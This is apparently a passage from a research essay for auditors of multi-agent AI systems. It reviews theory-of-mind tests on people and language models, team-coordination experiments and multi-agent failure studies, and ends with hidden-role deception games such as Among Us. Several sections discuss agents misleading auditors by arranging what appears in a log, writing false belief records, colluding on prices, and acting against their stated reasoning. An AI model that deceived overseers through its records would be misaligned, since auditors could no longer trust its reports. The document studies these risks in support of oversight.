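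Bloom and German disagreed, partly because passing the test takes more than an understanding of beliefs. A child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. When researchers simplified the questions or added memory aids, children passed six months to a year earlier. Three-year-olds also fail similar tests that don't involve beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it, and asks what the photograph shows. A three-year-old who fails the Sally-Anne test may therefore just find it hard to set aside what is in front of her.

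The other objection was that children take account of other minds long before they pass the Sally-Anne test. In a 1996 study by O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf. When they asked a parent to get it down, they were more likely to name the toy and point to the shelf if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. These children would fail the test, yet they adjusted what they communicated to what the parent knew.

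Bloom and German thought that a pass on the false-belief test is informative, whereas a failure may have many causes, so they didn't want to abolish the test. Their rule is sensible for toddlers and chimpanzees, but it works less well for a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of stories about Sally.

### One ability or several

If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should usually do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity, one of the main kinds of evidence for construct validity.

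*Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports very little correlation between people's scores on two popular tests of theory of mind. Strange Stories asks people to explain remarks such as jokes and lies, and Reading the Mind in the Eyes asks them to judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Across 27 samples, the average correlation was 0.089, which means that scores on one test accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. The 99.9% confidence interval ran from −0.001 to 0.178, so the true correlation could be zero and is very unlikely to be large.

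Language skill explains much of the variation in test scores. In one study that Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite, vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores. Some famous results also shrank in replications. An early study asked autistic children to put pictures into an order that made sense of a character's intentions, and they scored 1.7 standard deviations below other children. In the replications, the pooled difference was 0.04 standard deviations. For Strange Stories, the gap fell from 1.7 to 0.23. In many studies, scores did not predict empathy, everyday social skills or relations with peers. That last result should trouble an auditor most, because the purpose of testing an agent is to learn how it will deal with others.

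Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a notice from Warnell's laboratory at Texas State University, reports that the measures were unrelated in all three groups. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, concluded that most of the classic tests do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all.

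Some researchers defend the tests. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* argues that the concepts behind them belong together. Sally's desire for the chocolate explains why she searches, her belief explains where she searches, and what she saw earlier explains the belief. Anyone who can reason about one of these should have some grip on the others, so scores on the tests ought to be related, all else being equal. But the tests usually differ in other ways. One may involve reading a long story and another looking at faces. Healthy adults also score near the top of many tests, which leaves little variation to correlate. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog post replying to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, argues that each test can capture a different aspect of theory of mind even if their scores don't correlate. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation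 to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, also think theory of mind may have several components, and say it is still an open question whether it is a single thing.

This defence may well justify the individual tests, but it doesn't help a vendor much. If theory of mind is a set of loosely connected skills, an agent's good score on stories about lies is weak evidence that it can work out what a rival bidder knows.

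### The test moves to language models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks and suggested in 2023 that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in them. Ullman replied the same year that models failed when he made trivial changes to such tasks. If Anne moves the chocolate to a glass box, for instance, Sally can see it as soon as she walks in, and a model that still predicts she will look in the basket is probably repeating a familiar story. Shapira and colleagues ran further stress tests. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection from Ullman and from Shapira's group as saying that the models matched shallow patterns instead of reasoning.

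The two sides were partly arguing about different things. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between a model that gives the same answers as people and one that reaches them by the same kind of computation. The passes Kosinski reported were evidence of matching answers. Small alterations to the stories indirectly test whether the computation matches, since two procedures that agree on the standard story may disagree on an altered one.

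More recent work shows how fragile the results can be in small models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or misses it. Each passage stopped just before naming a place, with words such as "Dave looks for the book in the" or "Dave thinks the book is in the". The researchers checked which place the model gave a higher probability.

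After the first stage of training, only the two largest models in the study's main family, with about 7 and 13 billion parameters, did better than chance on false beliefs, and only when the sentence contained a word like "thinks". Without such a word they did worse than chance, although later training improved the larger model considerably. The word also made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had seen everything. A heading like "Supposed beliefs" in North's record might similarly lead a weak model to record a mistake that the other agent hasn't made.

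Test designers often give no evidence that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks on many subjects. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them gave any such evidence, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

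### Predicting a move and failing to answer it

In most of these tests, the model reads about people and answers questions about them but never has to interact with them. Riemer and colleagues regard this as the central flaw. They distinguish literal from functional theory of mind and measure each separately.

For literal theory of mind, suppose another agent makes the moves a₁ to a_T over T rounds, and the model predicts the moves â₁ to â_T. The model's loss is

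$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

where φ picks out the feature of interest, such as the moves themselves or the intentions behind them, and D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In the experiments, this is just the percentage of moves the model predicts wrongly.

The measure of functional theory of mind is regret:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

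Here r_t is the reward the model gets in round t, and r_t* is the reward it would have got from the best possible play against this partner.

Riemer and colleagues tested both with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent played the same move every time. If that move was rock, any sensible player should notice after a few rounds and play paper until the end. The researchers asked each model to predict the opponent's moves and, separately, to choose its own. They also calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

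| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

A perfect player would win all 100 rounds. Llama-2 70B Chat had a regret of 0.857 per round, which means it won only about 14 more rounds than it lost. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have won about 88 more than it lost, since only about 8 in 100 predictions were wrong and each wrong one leads to a tie or a loss. Most of its regret therefore came from failing to act on correct predictions.

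The Llama models behaved roughly as if they were choosing at random. Mixing the three moves evenly is the standard advice against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it. Against an opponent that always plays rock, it scores an average of one point less per round than always playing paper.

Riemer and colleagues tried to fix this in Mixtral by putting the prediction in front of the model before it moved, which is roughly what a compulsory record would do. The supplied predictions were right 92% of the time, and following them would have reduced regret to 0.119, but it stayed at 0.643. Giving a newer model, Llama-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move roughly halved its regret, from 0.444 to 0.238. Telling it to maximise its reward and removing the table of payoffs from the prompt reduced regret further, to 0.103. The simple learning program still did slightly better, without being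 given the payoffs or the opponent's move.

The form of the question also mattered a great deal. Mixtral's predictions were right 96.7% of the time when the researchers read them directly from the probabilities it gave to each move, 59.6% when it had to write out an answer, and 33.5%, about what random guessing would achieve, when it had to reason in writing first. The opponent was equally easy to predict in all three cases. A written record is much closer to the last two formats, so a rule requiring one could produce worse information than the agent's network contains.

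These are old open models, and Riemer and colleagues concede that a little training on the games would easily remove the gap. In a later experiment with the same kind of opponent, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering, played rock-paper-scissors well. But it predicted only 63.7% of its opponent's moves and would have done far worse if it had acted on its predictions. Against opponents that responded to its own moves, it played very well in a coordination game, but its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906.

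DeepSeek's result, unlike Llama's, suggests a problem for auditors. An agent like DeepSeek could deal well with its rivals and still record incorrect information about them, without intending to mislead.

### What newer models can do

Newer models do much better on written questions. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models on CogToM, a benchmark they built from 46 kinds of psychological task, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. Each item describes a scene and asks a question with four possible answers. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in different orders, so a model couldn't do well by favouring a particular letter. Llama-2 models scored between 45% and 55%. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%.

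Scores differed widely between skills. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and figurative language. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median was only about 20%. Random guessing would give 25%, so something in these questions must lead models to wrong answers, possibly what the model itself has read about the scene. Models scored about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. On many of the older tasks, the average score across models was between 90% and 100%, which makes it hard to tell good models apart.

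Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write most of the items, and they revised or dropped some after comparing its answers with those of human annotators. This may have made the test easier for GPT-5.1, so its score warrants some caution.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests models with a word game instead. Two teammates share four secret words, numbered one to four. In each turn, one of them receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives three public hints to the matching words. The other teammate and an eavesdropper both try to guess the code. The eavesdropper doesn't know the words but has seen all the earlier hints and codes. A good hint helps the teammate guess the code without revealing it to the eavesdropper.

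The researchers asked the model giving the hints to predict what the eavesdropper would guess. The eavesdropper got the code right in about 52% of turns. Every model except the older Llama 3.1 70B predicted that it would do so nearly every time, even in the first turn, when it could only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the secret words made no difference. These models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, seem to have attributed their own knowledge to the eavesdropper. Their hints did not fit their predictions, because a player who expected the eavesdropper to guess the code should have chosen different hints.

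A second experiment in the same game is relevant to when an agent should write its record. It adapts a children's test in which a child finds that a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, contains pencils, and has to say what she thought was inside before she saw them. In the game, the eavesdropper first guesses the four secret words. In a separate prompt, it learns the true words and has to say what it thought they were before. Most models could tell that they would not have known the right words, but none reproduced its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time. This is a demanding standard, since the model could not see its earlier answer. Still, the result is a good reason to make agents file entries before the outcome is known, because an agent that explains its beliefs after an auction has closed may only be reconstructing them.

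Lupu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and compared them with people on only ten games. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their game uses Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to converge on them without communicating. Two players each have a profession and see the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word.

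A gardener and a plumber might each try to pick the same word as the other from "rose", "pipe", "water" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "water" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If the gardener knows about the plumber but the plumber knows nothing about the gardener, and both are aware of this, the gardener should choose "pipe", the only word the plumber has a particular reason to pick. If neither knows the other's profession, they should ignore their own and choose "time", a common word unrelated to either.

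Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly 100% of games in the first two situations. Most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time, so these models did better than chance, but the better-informed player often failed to account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. With that instruction, most models succeeded in roughly 10% to 30% of games.

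Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to think about another mind, and then drawing the right conclusion. The instruction seems to have helped with the first step, which the usual tests never check because their questions are explicitly about Sally's beliefs. A compulsory record would also make an agent consider the other side when it might otherwise not have done so at all, and this could improve its behaviour even if no auditor ever read the entry.

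The benefit depends on the model, though. When Rocca and colleagues asked weaker models to reason about their partner, the reasoning often contradicted the information in the prompt about who knew what. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B were consistently coherent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, so its lead on coherence deserves less weight than its success in the games, which were scored without a judge.

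Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to change what others believe. The model gets a goal such as making a character, Olivia, believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It cannot talk to her and can only move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. The characters believe what they see. One solution is to put the clock in the cupboard while Olivia watches, send her out, and then take the clock away. Harder goals involve second-order beliefs or combine up to three of these tasks.

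The researchers ran six models on 600 tasks and gave the same tasks to 40 people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs with the setting of the story. People and models both succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people at creating false beliefs, but its odds of success were about one-sixth of its odds for true beliefs. At that ratio, a model that succeeded on 90% of true-belief tasks would succeed on about 60% of false-belief tasks.

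Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of written questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at causing them, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The gap between knowing and doing that Riemer and colleagues found in older models is therefore not permanent in language models, and it seems to have closed first in one of the most capable. But the characters in these tasks have no goals and never act on their own, so they are much simpler than a rival bidder.

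### What a score tells an auditor

Suppose the vendor of North's model advertises a score of 90% on a test like CogToM. The auditor can reasonably assume that the model can answer written questions about other people's beliefs when asked. If North's entry implies that South had read a message that only North received, the auditor should be slower to blame a lack of ability and should check whether the harness gave North the right information, or whether North had a reason to write something false.

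The score is poor evidence that any particular entry is correct. In a test story, a narrator lists everything that happened and who saw it, whereas North has only a few bids and a message to work from in the glove auction. Errors also accumulate, so a record of ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, is entirely right only about 35% of the time.

The score also doesn't show that North used its entries when it bid. The operator can get some evidence on this with Riemer and colleagues' method. It could run North in a hundred practice auctions against bidders whose plans the operator controls, and record how often North's entries are right, how much North overpays, and how much North would have overpaid if it had always made the best bid given its entries. If North overpays by much more than that last amount, it is not making good use of its entries. If it overpays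 by much less, something other than the entries is probably guiding its bids, and the auditor should not treat the entries as an explanation of them. A match would be encouraging but would not prove that the entries caused the bids, which takes a different kind of experiment.

Such a test should vary who knows what, as Rocca and colleagues did, because models that do well when everyone has the same information often fail when some know things that others don't. It should also use the same prompts, tools and record format as the real auctions. Mixtral's predictions went from nearly perfect to useless when the researchers changed how they asked for them, so a vendor's score with one format may not hold for another.

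High scores can even be a reason for more checking. An agent that can influence what Olivia believes by arranging for her to see the clock go into the cupboard may also be able to influence what an auditor believes by arranging what appears in a log. Slater and colleagues did not test whether models would do this to a supervisor, and a model that can mislead might not be inclined to. But when an agent would gain from a false entry, its skill at influencing beliefs makes its log less trustworthy.

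An auditor should not exempt a weak model because it fails theory-of-mind tests, though a vendor might argue that such a model cannot deceive or collude. DeepSeek's model predicted its opponent badly and still beat it, and Mill could keep its prices high without any model of Harbour's beliefs. A low score is a reason to distrust what the agent writes about others and to focus on its bids and prices.

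## Experiments on coordination failures

Explicit models of teammates could help agents cooperate on a shared goal and help an outsider find out why a team failed. Researchers have mostly tested only whether these models improve the team's performance.

### Teams that keep notes

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) put three language-model agents in a text game about defusing bombs. Five rooms contained five bombs, and each bomb needed one to three cuts with coloured wire cutters in the right order. Each agent carried cutters in two of the three colours. It could see what was in its own room and where its teammates were, but it learned what they had done only if they told it. The team had 30 rounds and scored 10 points per cut, up to 90.

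In one version of the game, each agent also kept a written "belief state", which it updated after every observation and read before its next action. The table compares GPT-4 teams with and without belief states.

| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 90 | 90 |
| Rounds needed | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions the rules allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about what it knew itself | 80.0% | 97.2% |
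| Correct about what a teammate knew | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about what a teammate thought it knew | 64.3% | 69.4% |

"Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models" (2023) tested teams of GPT-4 agents in a bomb-defusal game, with and without a written record of their beliefs about the game. Both kinds of team defused every bomb, but those with the record were more than twice as fast. They were almost as quick as agents trained on the game for 45 million steps, which finished in 11 rounds. The experiment was small, with three trials per condition, and the models are now old.

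The record also contained little about other agents. It listed the rooms, the bombs, and each teammate's location and tools, but not what any teammate believed. Without it, the agents remembered only the previous two rounds, so it probably helped mostly as a memory aid. An agent that remembers who was in the room when a bomb was defused will also find it easier to say who knows about it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping notes, but weaker evidence for including other agents' mental states in them.

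Li and colleagues suggested that future work add teammates' knowledge to the record, so that researchers could compare what Alpha writes about Charlie's beliefs with what Charlie writes about its own. Their experiment did not test how many mistakes this would catch.

### Testing a guess about a partner

A year later, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does write about other agents. It proposes several hypotheses in plain language about a partner's strategy, such as "always defects", and uses each one to predict what the partner will do next. A correct prediction earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The agent then updates the value V of the hypothesis:

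$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Once a hypothesis's value passes 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis until the value falls below 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass 0.7, and one wrong prediction then lowers it to about 0.23. The agent therefore has a much better basis for confidence than North had in the auction.

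In one test game, two players in a divided kitchen had to cook and deliver tomato soup. One side was closer to the tomatoes and the other to the delivery point, so the players did best by specialising. Hypothetical Minds earned more than every comparison agent in every version of this game. Its lead was clearest when the partner was competent. When the partner did nothing useful, simpler language-model agents did fairly well, since there was little to coordinate.

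The researchers tested the method's components in a different game, a version of rock-paper-scissors. Agents that tested their hypotheses did better than agents that only wrote them down. GPT-4 sometimes guessed the opponent's strategy correctly without testing, but not reliably. A rule that requires agents to state a partner's goal would therefore miss much of the benefit unless it also required them to check the statement against what the partner does next.

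In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, Hypothetical Minds often identified its partner's strategy correctly but still earned less than OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Cross and colleagues think it wasted time walking to distant resources when closer ones were available. An auditor could check the record of the agent's predictions about its partner. If they kept coming true, a misreading of the partner would be a less likely cause of the low earnings, and the auditor should look for the problem in the agent's route planning.

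Some evidence suggests that modelling a partner can make an agent easier to understand without improving the team's results. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an AI partner in a simulated kitchen. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind module had no significant effect on team performance, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them better. They relied more on its behaviour than on its messages, and teams did worse when both sides could send messages. Unlike the participants, an auditor reading a log afterwards can't watch the agent and adjust to it.

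### Two sensible guesses that fail together

If two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side, they block each other. They stay blocked if each waits for the other to move, or if neither thinks about the other and both step to the other side. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), shows that language-model agents can get stuck in this way when they reason about each other at mismatched depths.

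In the simplest experiment, two agents chose A or B in each of 15 rounds without communicating. Each earned 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same, and they always started on the same option. A zero-order agent ignored its partner's reasoning, while first-order and second-order agents assumed their partner reasoned one order below them.

When agents could see only the previous round, a first-order agent scored the full 75 points with either a zero-order or a second-order partner. Two first-order agents were mismatched and scored 0, because after each failure both expected the other to switch, so neither did. Every other mismatched pair also scored 0. In a simulated kitchen, matched pairs finished in about 44 to 51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took between 84 and the limit of 100.

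Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It starts with three equally weighted hypotheses, one for each depth. Whenever a hypothesis wrongly predicts the partner's action, its weight is divided by e (about 2.7). For example, if only the first-order hypothesis is wrong in the first test, its probability drops from 33% to about 16%.

In one kitchen run, the agents didn't need to coordinate during the first four steps, so those steps revealed nothing about the partner's depth. At step 5, both agents' goal was to approach the pot. A zero-order partner walked into the same space and blocked the way, whereas a first-order partner waited. The adaptive agent then updated its weights, and at step 6 it gave way if the partner was zero-order and went ahead if the partner was first-order. An auditor could follow this quite easily from a log of the weights, predictions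 and actions.

The weights show only which of the three imagined partners best predicts the real partner's actions. Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with a simple greedy program, and the agent gave "zero-order" an average weight of 0.75 and "second-order" 0.18. The program wasn't reasoning about anyone, so an auditor shouldn't read the 0.18 as evidence that it might have been.

Mismatched depth also matters less when coordination is easier or agents behave less predictably. With three options instead of two, and a setting that made the model's answers more varied, two first-order agents, whose depths are mismatched, averaged 54 points. A matched pair, in which a first-order agent played first with a second-order partner, averaged 46.

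A rule on records should require each entry to contain a prediction as well as a goal. Both first-order agents could correctly record that their partner wanted to choose differently. The error would appear only in the prediction "partner will switch next round", which would be wrong 15 times in a row.

Agents can also fail to coordinate because they have learned different conventions. In the thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so teams develop conventions about what a hint means. Agents trained on recorded games scored well with familiar partners but much worse with new ones.

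Mirakhor's method, BEACON, sorts the recorded games by convention and trains specialist agents for each one. It then trains a new agent to play well with all of them. In the final stage, this agent learns from alternative outcomes generated by models of what players believe. BEACON coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than earlier methods did, and it trained on fewer than 6 billion frames, while strong competing methods used 20 billion or more. The agent improved more slowly without the alternative outcomes, but training became unstable when it relied on them too heavily.

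These belief models helped agents coordinate during training but gave auditors no record to read, so agents can coordinate better without becoming easier to audit. Operators also shouldn't test an agent only with copies of itself, because the copies might coordinate perfectly by using a shared convention that other agents have never learned.

### Changing what an agent believes

The nearest thing to a test of auditing comes from agents trained in video games. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, designed "concept bottleneck policies", which Grupen developed further in the thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023). An ordinary network goes straight from what an agent observes to an action. A concept bottleneck splits this into two steps:

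$$\hat{c} = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid \hat{c})$$

Here o is the observation, ĉ is a list of estimates that people can understand, and a is the action. The list might include a teammate's position, the direction the teammate is facing and whether it is carrying soup. The second step receives only this list, so any information that affects the action has to pass through it. Training penalizes the agent for wrong estimates as well as for playing badly.

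An experimenter can replace one agent's estimate of another agent's goal with a fixed value and measure how much the team's reward falls. The reward should fall if the agents rely on each other but change little if they work independently.

The thesis tested this in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, so players could cook together or separately. In one team, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other handled dishes and deliveries. Replacing their estimates about each other made the reward collapse. In another team, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same edits did no harm. The coordinating agents depended almost entirely on which way their teammate was facing. New agents trained without that concept relied instead on whether the teammate had soup.

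To find agents that contributed nothing, the researchers scrambled an agent's estimates about itself, including its own position. This sharply reduced the reward for teams in which both agents worked. In a team where one agent never moved, scrambling the idle agent's estimates did not change the reward. An auditor should still check what the agent was doing, because the reward might also stay the same if a teammate could take over its work.

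Clean Up, a game in which fruit grows only if somebody cleans a river, provides a more complicated example. A statistical comparison of all the edits to the agents' concepts indicated that Agent 1 was free-riding. It watched Agent 4, which did the cleaning, and moved in to eat the fruit that appeared afterwards. When the researchers disrupted Agent 1's estimate of Agent 4 or of the pollution, Agent 1 ran into Agent 2. The edits therefore affected the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, and an auditor who looked only at this joint effect would have mistaken it for coordination.

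With this method, the agent has to use the listed concepts to choose its action, which an auditor can't assume of a written record. In these games, the agents also performed about as well as ordinary ones. That result probably depends on a good list of concepts. If the list omits something important, the agent must either do without it or receive it through a side channel, which makes the listed concepts a less complete explanation. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a human expert supplies the concepts and can correct wrong estimates while the agents are running. Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use concepts to divide credit among teammates, aiming to make agents interpretable without making them perform worse.

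The larger obstacle for North is that nobody can supply a rival bidder's true goals during training, the way a game can supply every player's true position. The concepts in the kitchen were also physical facts, such as which way a cook is facing, that can be known without inferring a goal.

### How often wrong beliefs cause the failure

Records of teammates' goals can prevent only the failures that come from misunderstanding teammates. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used classification of failures in teams of language-model agents. It defines 14 kinds of failure, based on a close study of about 150 traces of agents' runs, and applies them to more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Problems with the system's design, such as agents ignoring the task specification, accounted for 44.2% of failures. Misalignment between agents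 accounted for 32.3%, and most of the rest involved poor checking or stopping too early.

The category "misalignment between agents" is much broader than the lack of theory of mind its name suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown with the same total. The largest part, 13.2 percentage points, is agents acting against their stated reasoning. Drifting away from the task makes up 7.4 points, and failing to ask for clarification 6.8. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for only 1.9 points and withholding information for 0.8.

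Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for cases in which an agent had clearly failed to account for what a teammate knew or wanted. Of 242 traces labeled as misalignment, they could turn only 39 (16%) into clean questions about a teammate. They had already excluded 258 others from mathematics tasks, in which the "teammate" was just a program that ran code.

The 16% figure is rough because most of the traces came from one framework, and the rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the model that produced them. Ishfaq and Melo also rejected traces that didn't contain enough evidence to identify a better action, so they probably missed some real misunderstandings. Better records might have helped identify more of them. Still, it would be a mistake to promise that a record of teammates' goals would address a third of all failures.

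In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 tasks that one agent could usually solve alone, then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo performance. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs. The pairs did worst on spatial tasks, where they might use different coordinate systems or make one wrong turn that spoiled the rest of a route.

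In the failed conversations, agents often invented facts that neither had received, didn't ask their partner for missing information, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Adding instructions about these four behaviors to the prompt closed a substantial part of the gap. Training can also help, though the gains may be modest. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), the share of small models' conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0% after training. These percentages are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with the 32.3% share of failures.

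If a few lines in a prompt can prevent many misunderstandings, the case for compulsory records depends more on whether they help diagnose failures. Failures are hard to diagnose. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal. In its tests, several language models given the team's final response and the correct answer identified different detailed causes of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes can interact. It also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look more trustworthy than it is.

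### The line that would show the mistake

One of Ishfaq and Melo's 39 cases involves a Supervisor agent and a Spotify agent that needed access to a user's music account. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, a code that a program uses in place of a password. The Supervisor worked with account passwords, which the Spotify agent couldn't use.

The Supervisor did not keep a record of what it thought the Spotify agent wanted. If it had used the same form as North, its entry might have looked like this, with the mistake in bold:

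| Field | Supervisor's entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent | Spotify agent | The list of agents in the run |
| Supposed goal | Get into the user's account | The Spotify agent's instructions |
| **Supposed beliefs** | **Thinks it needs the account password** | **Its earlier request for an access token** |
| Evidence | Accounts normally require a password | Whether the entry cites the request |
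| Confidence | 0.9 | Whether the evidence justifies it |
| Action that follows | Supply the password | The Supervisor's next action |

The supposed goal is correct and the mistake is in the first-order belief, so a rule that required only goals would miss the problem. The evidence line suggests that the Supervisor relied on a general assumption and overlooked the request, so the auditor can check whether the request reached it. If the harness never delivered the request, the operator should fix the harness. If the Supervisor received the request and ignored it, the operator might make agents quote a teammate's latest request before they act on it.

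If the Supervisor had correctly written "needs an access token" in its entry but still supplied a password, the failure would belong with the cases where an agent's action contradicts its reasoning. More information about the Spotify agent probably wouldn't help.

The auditor could have found the mismatch without the record, because the request for a token was already in the log. The record would help the auditor find it faster, especially in a run with hundreds of messages, and give a better idea of which fault to look for. To measure this advantage, researchers could plant known faults in a few hundred runs, for example by dropping a message in some and giving an agent a false description of its teammate in others. Half the auditors would get only the ordinary logs, and the other half would also get the agents' records. The researchers could then compare how often each group found the real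 cause, how long it took, and how often a plausible but wrong entry misled it.

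## Experiments on deception

Teammates rarely have a reason to falsify their records, but deceivers do, and business auditors aren't told who lied. In hidden-role games, researchers can find out, because the program running the game assigns the secret roles and logs every move. They can then score each player's guesses about the others and check every alibi. Gao, Yang and colleagues used Werewolf in this way. Newer projects based on the games Among Us and Avalon also make agents state their beliefs about other players at set points, much as a record-keeping rule would.

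### Beliefs before and after a meeting

In Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish on a spaceship. The rest are impostors, who know one another and try to kill the crewmates without getting caught. When somebody reports a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if they match the crewmates in number or if time runs out.

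Mirakhor built a text version of the game, AmongUs-X, in the same thesis as BEACON, and ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families. In 1,920 games, all the players ran on the same model. In the other 6,798, one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors. At every meeting, before anyone spoke and again just before the vote, the program asked each living player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor and how it expected to vote. For the 11 open-weight models, the program also asked whether a given player was the impostor and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word, which gave a measure that did not depend on what the agent chose to write.

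Mirakhor calculated eight measures from these answers and the game log:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | A player's stated probabilities and the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | Crewmates' suspicion of an impostor before and after a meeting |
| Social influence | The other players' voting intentions before and after a meeting |
| Belief volatility | One player's suspicions before and after a meeting |
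| Consensus | The voting intentions of players on the same side |
| Alibi grounding | The rooms a player says it visited and the rooms it did visit |
| Zero-shot coordination | The movements and claims of players on the same side, who have no private channel |
| Objective-viability | A player's progress towards its goal and how long it survives |

Deceptive efficacy matters most here. For impostor *i* it is

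$$\Delta S_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j \in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i) - b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right)$$

where b_j(i) is the probability crewmate *j* gives to *i* being an impostor, and O_i is the set of crewmates who answered both times. If two crewmates' suspicions fall from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.2, the impostor scores 0.1.

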